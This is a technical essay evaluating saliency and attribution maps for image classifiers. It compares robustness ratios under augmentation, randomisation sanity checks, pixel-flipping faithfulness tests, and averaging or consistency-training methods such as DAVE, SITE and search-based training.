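The averaging step comes from *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which used it to remove noise from maps before comparing them. The paper tested up to 300 copies, and the results changed little after 50. Averaging strongly affected gradient-based methods but hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or the positive-only form of LRP, which suggests that noise is mainly a problem for gradient-based maps.

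Covering parts by hand is slow for hundreds of photographs. It is quicker to black out the rotated photograph's pixels in two orders, one from its own map and one from the original photograph's map, rotated to match. If the evidence has changed, which is the case that concerns Jiao and colleagues, the order from the rotated photograph's own map should lower the probability faster. If the method is merely noisy, neither order should lower it much faster than the other.

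Running the method on an exactly invariant network, with whole-pixel shifts, rules out interpolation and a change of evidence as causes of fragile maps. If the maps are still fragile, the method is at fault. Passing the test does not rule out a fault in the method, because maps can become fragile on a network that is only nearly invariant, as Crabbé and van der Schaar found.

The causes overlap somewhat. For example, a strong green tint that makes a lemon look like a lime changes the evidence and also makes it unreasonable to expect a stable map. Several causes can also act at once, so a positive result for one doesn't rule out the others.

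### High ratios from maps that ignore the network

An edge detector marks places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, using no classifier and no training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the detector's output with the attribution maps of an ImageNet classifier and found that some of the maps, particularly those of Guided Backpropagation, looked strikingly similar to it. They warn of confirmation bias, because people expect the evidence for "dog" to be at the dog's edges.

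An edge detector would get a high robustness ratio. If a row of four pixels has values 10, 10, 80 and 80, the differences between neighbours are 0, 70 and 0. Brightening the row by 20 gives 30, 30, 100 and 100, which leaves the differences unchanged. The edge map therefore stays the same unless some pixels reach pure white, so its $S$ is at the maximum, equal to the best ratio that Tětková and Hansen measured for any real method. The edges rotate with the photograph, so apart from interpolation the edge detector would do well on geometric augmentations too.

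A fixed patch in the centre of the frame is just as stable under colour augmentations. It also scores highly under translation, even though that test should penalise a map that stays in place while the dog moves. If the patch is a square 100 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 map and the photograph moves 13 pixels sideways, the patch still overlaps 87% of its shifted copy, and the correlation is about 0.84. Averaged over all shifts from 0 to 13 pixels, the correlation is about 0.92, which gives an $S$ of about 0.97. The highest ratio for translation in the ImageNet results was 0.875, so the fixed patch would have scored higher than every method in the study.

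Some studies already include controls of this kind. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, includes "Centre" and "Random" maps that depend on neither the network's weights nor the class. A study of robustness ratios could easily add an edge detector and a central patch to its table. A method that scored no better than these controls could still be good, but its ratio would not be evidence that it is.

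Real methods can produce nearly fixed maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measured how much maps change when the input changes slightly, with lower values for more stable maps. On a vision transformer, Attention Rollout, which combines the transformer's attention weights across layers, scored 0.090, compared with 17.18 for Grad-CAM++. But Attention Rollout's maps were nearly flat and didn't single out any part of the picture.

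### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argues that Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution mostly reconstruct the input picture. The proof is for a small convolutional network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so a map that describes it should look like noise.

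Each filter $w$ in the network responds to a small patch $y$ of the picture if $w\cdot y$ is positive, and it contributes to the class score through a weight $V$. The backward pass adds up the filters, each multiplied by its $V$. Guided Backpropagation keeps a filter only if it responded to the patch and its $V$ is positive. Random filters point in all directions, but the ones that responded to the patch point, on average, in the direction of the patch itself:

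$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With enough filters, their sum is close to a copy of the patch, and the patches together make up a copy of the picture. The result is the same for every class.

With Gradients, the values of $V$ are positive and negative equally often, so the filter copies cancel and leave noise. Deconvolution keeps only positive values of $V$ but ignores whether a filter responded, so its filters also average out to noise. Adding max-pooling changes this because it tends to select filters that responded. This fits Deconvolution's low geometric ratios on the ResNet50, which has only one max-pooling layer.

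Training makes the recovery partial, because the convolutional layers of a trained VGG-16 filter out some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights up to the last group of convolutional layers and randomised everything after it. The Guided Backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. So the map depends on what the convolutional layers have learned and hardly at all on the final layers, which choose between classes.

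They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The Gradients map changed significantly, but the Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution maps barely changed despite the new classification, a failure that improves a method's score on $S$.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues turned the same concern into a general test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In another version, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that stays much the same under either treatment can't explain much about what the original network learned.

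Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the layer randomization test. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients and Input x Gradient gave a mixed result on an ImageNet classifier. After several blocks of layers were randomized, their maps still looked like the bird in the test picture, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the picture, and a picture's outline remains visible even when it is multiplied by random numbers.

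These results suggest that Guided Backpropagation's high ratios reveal little about the classifier, but later work has considerably weakened the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the usual pictures contain one centred object. Even a random network's map may highlight that object because nothing else is there, and the object is also the correct answer. They joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation marked both halves for a random network, but only the espresso for the trained one. Both Guided Backpropagation and Gradients passed this version of the test.

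This finding is compatible with that of Nie and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because Yona and Greenfeld changed the network, whereas Nie and colleagues mainly changed the class. Training on the pairs could have made the convolutional layers filter out baboons, and Guided Backpropagation depends on those layers. Its maps may therefore reflect which parts of a picture the network processes at all, but not why it scores one class above another.

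Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the randomisation test. First, noisy maps score well, because the test rewards low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and two unrelated noise patterns have almost none. Second, randomising the last layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. ResNets have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, and in a ResNet-34 the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. Strong signals from earlier layers also tend to stay strong. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the chance that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%. Binder and colleagues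 recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on the maps, not to rank methods that pass.

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test. Their Smooth version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies before comparing them. This narrowed the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains some of the gap but not most of it. Their Efficient version avoids comparing maps directly. It measures how much the map's entropy $\xi$, a measure of how spread out its scores are, rises when the whole network becomes random:

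$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map of the random network. No method did best across all four combinations of network and dataset.

The randomisation test and the robustness ratio each detect a failure that the other misses. Pure noise passes the randomisation test, but its $S$ is close to zero. An edge detector fails the randomisation test even though its $S$ is at its upper limit. A method that does well on both is therefore more credible than one that does well on only one.

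### Pixel flipping

Neither test checks whether the marked pixels affect the prediction. Tětková and Hansen did this with pixel flipping, on the original photographs that the network classified correctly. They turned pixels black in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and divided the probability of the correct class at each step by its starting value. They stopped at 20% of the pixels, about 10,000 in a picture of 224 by 224. The score is the area above the resulting curve, as a share of the largest possible area:

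$$F = \frac{1}{0.2}\int_0^{0.2}\left[1-\frac{P(q)}{P(0)}\right]dq$$

Here $P(q)$ is the probability after a share $q$ of the pixels has turned black. Suppose the probability of "pomeranian" falls from 0.90 to 0.45 after 10% of the pixels and to 0.09 after 20%. The relative probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The average gap between the curve and 1 is therefore 0.25 in the first half and 0.70 in the second, and $F$ is the mean of the two, 0.475. A higher score means that the map ranks the pixels that matter earlier.

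They then plotted each method's pixel-flipping score against its average $S$ over all six augmentations. The three forms of LRP did well on both. Their average ratios, calculated from the published results, are 0.91 for EpsilonPlusFlat, 0.79 for EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat and 0.64 for EpsilonGammaBox. Guided Backpropagation had the highest average ratio, 0.93, but it and Deconvolution had lower pixel-flipping scores than most other methods. This did not surprise Tětková and Hansen, given the work of Nie and colleagues.

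Deconvolution's average ratio of 0.71 is a little misleading, because plotting colour and geometric augmentations separately would put it in two very different places.

### Are blacked-out pictures a fair test?

A photograph with thousands of black pixels is unlike anything in the training set, so the probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence has been removed. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated this by including a map of random noise. Scattered black pixels lowered the network's output regardless of what information the original pixels had contained.

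Tětková and Hansen's plot includes a baseline that blackens pixels in random order, which partly controls for the effect of making the picture look strange. A method well above the baseline must be doing more than that. But random order scatters the black pixels, whereas a smooth map blackens whole areas, so the baseline is stricter for smooth maps than for noisy ones.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) replaces the removed pixels more carefully, using a simple inpainting algorithm that estimates them from their surroundings. Even with inpainting, removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients lowered the output by far the fastest at first, but the decline then stagnated. The review links this to adversarial examples, which would mean that the method had found pixels that easily disrupt the network rather than pixels that show the dog.

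Another option is to retrain the network on the altered pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar. As *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains, the retrained network can then learn the class from the mask. For example, if the removed pixels form the outline of a dog, the network can identify the dog from the outline. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that this leakage strongly affects the results. Its test needs no retraining and hides the outline by filling each gap with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak by choosing masks independently of the picture and its class.

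Guided Backpropagation can do well in one test and badly in another. Binder and colleagues replaced square patches of each picture, 8 or 15 pixels wide, with the same patches from a blurred copy, starting with the 30 patches that had the highest average attribution. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly outperformed Gradients, Input x Gradient and Integrated Gradients. In Tětková and Hansen's test, Guided Backpropagation had one of the lowest scores.

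Scattered pixels probably explain part of the difference. With a noisy Gradients map, the test blackens isolated pixels, which disrupts the classifier in itself and inflates the method's score. This advantage disappears when every method removes patches of the same size. The plot is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that Guided Backpropagation is unfaithful, although there is still evidence that its maps hardly depend on the class. LRP's result is more convincing because it did well in both tests, and Tětková and Hansen, unlike several of Binder's co-authors, had not helped to invent it.

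No single way of removing pixels has settled whether an attribution map is faithful to the classifier. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that the result depends on the size of the removed regions, what replaces them and which class's probability is tracked. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement for this reason. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that the network may process an altered image through a different internal route, which these tests don't check.

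### Combining the two scores

A method with a low ratio can still be highly faithful. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) compared attribution methods on networks that outline objects. A method that alters regions of the picture did best on a deletion test but was the least stable, while a gradient-based method was the most stable. The less stable method might well be the better choice for someone investigating a single photograph.

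In the table, "high" faithfulness means clearly better than removing pixels in random order, preferably with more than one kind of replacement.

| Ratio | Faithfulness | What we may conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The map probably marks evidence that the network uses, and that evidence stays in place under these augmentations | Whether the map changes when the weights are random, and whether it beats an edge detector |
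| High | Low | The stability probably comes from the picture or the method, and is no reason to trust the map | Whether the map changes for a different class, and whether blurred patches give the same faithfulness result |
| Low | High | The map may be right about each photograph, but we shouldn't generalise from one photograph to a slightly different one | Whether covering the same parts has a different effect after the augmentation |
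| Low | Low | The map is a poor guide to this network | Whether interpolation or an unsuitable baseline lowered the ratio, and whether another method does better on the same photographs |

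## Can averaging or training narrow the gap?

Tětková and Hansen tested whether training a network on altered photographs, such as rotated ones, would make its maps more stable, and found that it made almost no difference to their ratios. Averaging the maps of many altered copies of a photograph and penalising inconsistent maps during training look more promising, but both can produce stable maps that aren't faithful.

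### Ordinary augmented training

Tětková and Hansen trained a "full" version of each of their network designs with TrivialAugment and a "limited" version without it. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen change, such as a rotation, shift or change in brightness, to each training picture at a random strength. Accuracy was almost the same either way. ResNet50 scored 80.28% with TrivialAugment and 79.89% without it, and VGG16 scored 73.43% and 73.49%.

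They then measured $S$ for both ResNet50s over the same intervals, using 391 photographs for the full version and 385 for the limited one. The differences were negligible, and they concluded that training with augmentation does not reduce the problem.

If training raised the map's score and the probability's score in the same proportion, their ratio would not show the improvement, but any such improvement would be small here. For example, suppose the probability scores were 0.95 with TrivialAugment and 0.90 without it. If both networks had the ratio of 0.468 that Gradients had under brightness, the map scores would be 0.44 and 0.42.

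A more serious limitation is that the "limited" network was also trained with a lot of augmentation. Its training used random crops, mirror images and random erasing, which blanks out part of a picture. Cropping and resizing a picture shifts and rescales its contents, so both networks were trained on two of the six test augmentations. For both networks, the published training command also includes mixup and CutMix, which combine pictures and their labels.

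The comparison therefore measures what TrivialAugment adds to an already heavy training recipe. The brightness result is the most informative, because the limited network's basic augmentations didn't include brightness changes. We still don't know whether a network trained without any augmentation would have less stable maps.

Mixup and CutMix may matter more than TrivialAugment. *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* proves that mixing images acts as a pixel-level penalty on the training loss. Both methods constrain the network's gradients with respect to the pixels, and CutMix's constraint depends on the distance between pixels. A Gradients map consists of these gradients, so both ResNet50s had already been trained in a way that affects their maps.

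Won, Bae and Kim (2025), in *Effects of mixed sample data augmentation on interpretability of neural networks*, found that several mixing methods made networks less interpretable, and that mixing the labels played a large part in this. Their first version, *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023), judged networks by their agreement with humans, their faithfulness and how many human-recognisable concepts they contained. The later version adds a deletion test that allows fairer comparisons between networks. In ordinary deletion tests, a network trained on pictures with missing patches tolerates missing patches better, so its probability falls more slowly even if its maps are just as accurate. The new test reduces this effect. Won and colleagues did not measure stability under test-time augmentation, so their results give a reason to repeat the ImageNet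 comparison without mixing but don't predict the outcome.

Ordinary augmentation, as used for Crabbé and van der Schaar's Augmented-CNN, controls the network's output but not its slope, so its small effect isn't surprising. They also cite work in which penalising curvature during training, which acts on the slope more directly, made maps harder to attack. However, a penalty on local curvature may not help much with a change as large as a 10-degree rotation.

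### Averaging over altered copies

Averaging leaves the network as it is. For explanations that should be invariant, such as a list of concepts, Crabbé and van der Schaar average over all the changes $g$ in a symmetry group $\mathcal{G}$:

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} e(gx)$$

Applying some change $h$ to the image first only reorders the terms of the sum, so the average stays the same. In experiments with concept explanations of heartbeat recordings and clothing pictures, invariance rose steadily with the number of changes in the average and became perfect when the average included the whole group. Invariance rose faster for one concept method than for the other, so the researchers recommend adding samples only until the explanation is invariant enough.

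Pixel maps need one more step. If we simply averaged the maps of a rotated Pomeranian, its face would be smeared around a circle. We therefore rotate each map back before averaging:

$$\bar e(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} g^{-1}e(gx)$$

To prove that the result is equivariant, replace $x$ with $hx$ and write $k = gh$, so that $g^{-1} = hk^{-1}$. As $g$ runs through the group, so does $k$, and therefore

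$$\bar e(hx) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} g^{-1}e(ghx) = h\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{G}} k^{-1}e(kx) = h\,\bar e(x)$$

The proof assumes nothing about the network or the attribution method. This makes it general, but it also means that the result holds for methods that ignore the image. One example is the earlier method that always marks the top middle pixel of a nine-pixel image. Averaging it over the four quarter turns raises its equivariance score from 0.25 to 1, but the averaged method still ignores the image, since it always gives a score of 1/4 to each of the four pixels next to the centre.

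For a method that does respond to the image, averaging can help a great deal. Suppose each map combines a part that moves with the image and noise that is unrelated from one copy to the next, and that two single maps have a correlation of $\rho$. Two averages of $n$ maps each then have a correlation of

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.12$, roughly the average for Gradients under rotation, this gives 0.58 for 10 copies and 0.87 for 50. The noise at neighbouring angles is probably correlated, so the real figures could be quite different.

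Averaging over everyday rotations, such as −20 to 20 degrees, makes the map only approximately equivariant because the range isn't a group. If the photograph is already tilted by 10 degrees, the average covers −10 to 30 degrees of the original, and only three quarters of the two ranges overlap.

### DAVE

*DAVE* averages maps for vision transformers, but first removes part of the gradient. It writes each layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a matrix that depends on the input $X$ and $B$ is a constant. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts, $L(X)$ itself and a term that comes from $L$ changing with $X$, and *DAVE* keeps only the first.

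A single number is enough to see why this could help. Let $f(x) = a(x)\,x$ with $a(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The derivative is

$$f'(x) = a(x) + x\,a'(x) = a(x) + 10x\cos(1000x)$$

Near $x = 1$, $a(x)$ stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but the other term swings between about −10 and 10. Dropping that other term removes nearly all the instability.

In a transformer's attention layers, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. *DAVE* treats these weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers and the gates in the activation units as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. As a result, if the dog's ear matters mainly because it directs the network's attention to the face, the ear may get too little credit.

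The method then makes 50 altered copies of the photograph. It mirrors each copy with a probability of one half, rotates it by up to 20 degrees either way, shifts it by up to 10% of the frame with wrapping at the edges, and adds noise. It reverses the mirroring, rotation and shift in the 50 results, averages them and multiplies the average by the photograph. As in Input x Gradient, this multiplication means that brightening the photograph could still change the map.

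The paper's direct evidence of stability under augmentation consists of example pictures. After a rotation of 5 degrees and shifts of 20 pixels sideways and 8 pixels vertically, the *DAVE* maps mark the same features as before, whereas the maps of AttnLRP and LeGrad, two other methods for transformers, do not. However, *DAVE* averages over a range that includes all of these changes (20 pixels is about 9% of the frame), and we would expect even a poor method to look fairly stable after such averaging.

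The numerical results are about whether the maps mark the right place. One test used a 2 by 2 grid of four photographs, each of a different class, and measured the share of positive attribution for a class that fell on that class's photograph. A map that ignored the class would score about 25%.

| Network | *DAVE* | Best other method | SmoothGrad | Input x Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.2% | 58.4% | 34.3% | 32.7% |
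| DeiT-B | 63.5% | 55.5% | 30.2% | 30.3% |
| DeiT III-B | 65.8% | 53.8% | 31.5% | 30.0% |
| DINO ViT-B | 51.3% | 50.0% | 33.1% | 33.3% |

SmoothGrad also averages over noisy copies, but it barely outperforms Input x Gradient, so averaging over noise can't account for much of the improvement. Most of it must come from dropping part of the gradient, turning the maps back, or both. In a second test, which measured the share of attribution inside a box around the object, *DAVE* scored highest on three networks. On ViT-B it scored 78.6%, behind an older LRP method at 80.8%.

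The paper tested faithfulness by removing the lowest-scoring pixels first and tracking the class probability. The probability stayed high longest with the *DAVE* maps, which suggests that the pixels they rank low are unimportant. The paper calls this stability, but it is stability under pixel removal, not under augmentation.

### What an averaged map explains

Averaging over 50 copies takes about 50 times as long as computing a single gradient. This is acceptable for one photograph but slow for a robustness study, which tests many versions of each photograph. With one-degree steps from −18 to 18 degrees, each photograph has 37 versions, and computing their averaged maps takes 1,850 forward and backward passes. The researchers saw no improvement in their tests beyond 50 copies.

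A more fundamental objection is that an averaged map describes a neighbourhood of images, while the user asked about one. Suppose a network recognises the Pomeranian by its face when the tilt is below 8 degrees and by the ball beyond that. A map averaged over 20 degrees either way gives 60% of its weight to the ball, although the network used only the face for the upright photograph. Averaging hides the switch from face to ball, which a user would want to know about. Crabbé and van der Schaar similarly advise enforcing invariance in explanations only if the model itself is invariant.

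The neighbourhood can also be larger than the word suggests. At the strongest setting that *DAVE* uses for ordinary transformers, the photograph keeps half its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. The noise is then stronger than what remains of the photograph, if the original pixel values have a standard deviation of about 1, which is the assumption behind this kind of mixing.

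For Gradients, we can say exactly what the average explains. Imagine a classifier that averages its own output over the altered copies, $\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_g f(gx)$. If every $g$ only rearranges pixels, its gradient is

$$\nabla\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} g^{-1}\,\nabla f(gx)$$

Averaging the Gradients maps of altered copies of a photograph produces a map that exactly describes a different classifier, one that averages its outputs over those copies. Some systems average their predictions this way to gain accuracy, and the averaged map is the right one for them. For a classifier that processes each photograph once, the averaged map is an approximation, and it is a good one only if the network uses much the same evidence across those copies.

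### Training for consistent maps

Consistency training changes the network instead. Jiao and colleagues write the general form as

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{attr}}\big(A(t(x), y),\; t(A(x, y))\big)$$

Here $A(x,y)$ is the map for image $x$ and class $y$, and $t$ is a geometric augmentation. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises any difference between the map of the altered image and the altered map of the original.

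Wang and Wang used a loss of this kind in SITE, a network that produces a map as part of each prediction. SITE computes features $z$ from the image and generates a "prototype" $w_c$ for each class $c$. The raw class score is $w_c\cdot z$, and the map consists of the products of the matching entries, which add up to the score. If $z = (2, 1)$ and the prototype for "dog" is $(3, 0.5)$, the map is $(6, 0.5)$ and the score is 6.5.

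One training method rotates and shifts the image, turns the resulting prototypes back, and penalises the network if a prototype differs from the features of a real, unaltered picture of its class. That target is the same whatever the rotation, so the prototypes have to move with the image.

They tested the network on CIFAR-10 with their self-consistency score, where 1 is perfect. SITE's own maps did better than those of every separate attribution method applied to it. They also applied these methods to an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same altered pictures:

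| Method | On SITE | On the ordinary ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Deconvolution | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Linear approximation | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gradients | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Training SITE's own maps to be consistent helped some of the other methods and hurt two. If the network had simply come to use more consistent evidence, we might have expected all of them to improve. Cosine similarity also makes the Gradients maps look more consistent than they are. Two unrelated maps of absolute values would score about 0.64 if the underlying derivatives follow a bell curve, so 0.72 may be little better than chance.

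Consistency did not visibly reduce accuracy. SITE scored 89.2% on unaltered pictures and the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 86.2%, although training only on altered pictures may have lowered both scores. The main drawback is that users have to train a special network, which is why Tětková and Hansen looked for similar robustness in methods that work on existing networks. SITE's explanation is also exact only for its last step. The features come from an ordinary ResNet-18, and each can depend on a large part of the picture, so the products show which features mattered but only roughly which pixels mattered.

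Other methods fine-tune an existing network until its Grad-CAM maps are consistent. Jiao and colleagues compare two of them, GC and CGC, with their own method. Optimizing a loss that contains gradients requires second-order gradients, which take more memory to compute. Training a ViT-B took 64.2 GB with CGC, compared with 33.7 GB for ordinary training.

### Searching for the evidence

Grad-CAM maps may be unfaithful, so the method of Jiao and colleagues searches for the evidence instead. It divides a photograph into 16 regions, starts from a black picture and reveals one region at a time. Each time, it picks the region that most improves a score, which is high when the visible regions are enough for a confident prediction and the hidden ones are not. It stops when the visible regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7.

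Suppose the search on the upright Pomeranian reveals the face first and then the chest. The method mirrors the photograph and checks whether the mirrored face also scores highest at the first step, and the mirrored chest at the second. If another region comes too close, the network pays a penalty:

$$\max\big(0,\; q_{\text{other}} - q_{\text{target}} + \delta\big)$$

Here $q$ is a region's score and $\delta$ is the required margin. With a margin of 0.1, a face that scores 0.50 and a ball that scores 0.55 give a penalty of 0.15. A further penalty applies if the face and chest together don't reach the probability of 0.7 in the mirrored photograph. The method uses only photographs that the network classifies correctly and confidently and whose evidence covers a small area.

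Running the search at every training step would be slow, so Jiao and colleagues apply the penalty once every 20 steps. One pass through ImageNet then takes 5.4 hours, about twice as long as ordinary training and the same as CGC.

These results are for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-100. Insertion reveals image regions in the order the map ranks them, and higher scores are better. Deletion hides the regions in the same order, and lower scores are better.

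| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Search-based | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The search-based method nearly doubled stability and lowered accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points. On the larger ViT-L/16, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23 and accuracy fell by 0.27 points.

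The stability score can rise just because the evidence regions get smaller. It divides the overlap of the regions before and after mirroring by their combined area, and lowers the result further if together they cover more than two thirds of the picture. Training shrank the regions from 55% of the picture to 31%. Two unrelated regions would score about 0.08 at the larger size and about 0.18 at the smaller, so shrinkage alone could produce an increase of about 0.10, compared with the measured increase of 0.13. However, one of the paper's own variations, which used only the confidence part of the score, reached a stability of 0.25 with regions as large as the baseline's. Stability can apparently improve without shrinkage, but a score that corrected for area would be more convincing.

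The insertion and deletion results may not show that the maps became more faithful, a problem Won and colleagues identified. Training taught the network to recognise a class from a few regions on a black background, which is almost what insertion measures, so the network may only have become better at the test.

For convolutional networks, Jiao and colleagues report accuracy on altered pictures but not the stability of the maps. These are the changes in percentage points:

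| Network | Unaltered | Crop | Rotation | Affine warp | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.30 | −0.13 | −0.16 | +0.79 | +0.82 |

The gains are small, and ConvNeXt-B got slightly worse under rotation and cropping. Better predictions on altered pictures would also raise the denominator of $S$, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap between map and prediction narrowed.

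### Consistent maps without consistent reasons

Training can reduce a loss on a network's gradients without changing which inputs the network relies on. For example, a score of $3x_1 + x_2$ with both pixels at 0.5 has gradient (3, 1), so the map marks pixel 1. Suppose the consistency loss requires the map to mark pixel 2 instead. Adding $0.01\sin(1000(x_2 - 0.5))$ changes the score by at most 0.01, but it changes the gradient to (3, 11), so the map now marks pixel 2. Setting pixel 1 to zero still lowers the score by 1.5, while setting pixel 2 to zero lowers it by only about 0.5.

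A real network might not learn anything so contrived, but the example shows that matching gradients don't guarantee matching evidence. The results for GC and CGC are consistent with this problem, since neither improved the stability of the search-based maps, but they don't prove it. Jiao and colleagues trained the transformers with Grad-ECLIP, a newer gradient-based method, instead of Grad-CAM, and they measured stability only with the search. GC and CGC may have made the Grad-ECLIP maps consistent without changing the evidence, or they may not have worked well on transformers.

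GC and CGC changed the networks' behaviour. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual poses and settings, a ViT-B scored 36.6% after plain fine-tuning, 38.8% with GC, 39.1% with CGC and 40.9% with the search-based method. Training on gradient-based maps thus gave more than half of the search-based method's improvement over plain fine-tuning, which would be hard to explain if the training had only rearranged the maps.

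Search-based maps are built from the network's outputs, by hiding whole regions and recording how the prediction changes. The ripple above would therefore hardly affect them. Training can change which region ranks first only by changing how the network responds when regions are missing. That response is close to what we mean by the evidence a network uses, so the search is a better training target than a gradient.

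Training still doesn't guarantee consistent evidence, because the network could learn to treat mostly black pictures consistently and go on using different evidence in complete photographs. Each of the 16 regions covers about 3,100 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, so a shift in evidence from the dog's eye to its nose might go unnoticed. Jiao and colleagues also measured stability with the same search they had used in training, and they measured it under mirroring, the change they use to describe the training.

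Grad-ECLIP, a different attribution method, gives a somewhat more independent check. On ViT-B/16, the share of its attribution inside the box around the object rose only from 74.0% to 75.0%, while the share for the search-based maps rose from 55.1% to 68.3%. On ViT-L/16, the Grad-ECLIP share rose from 44.8% to 50.5%, about the same as with CGC. Some of the improvement therefore carries over to a method that the search-based training did not use, but this test measures location, not stability. To measure the effect on the gap itself, we could compute $S$ for the same network before and after training, with an attribution method and a range of rotations that the training did not use. We could also cover the same parts of the object at each angle to check whether the evidence had become more consistent too.
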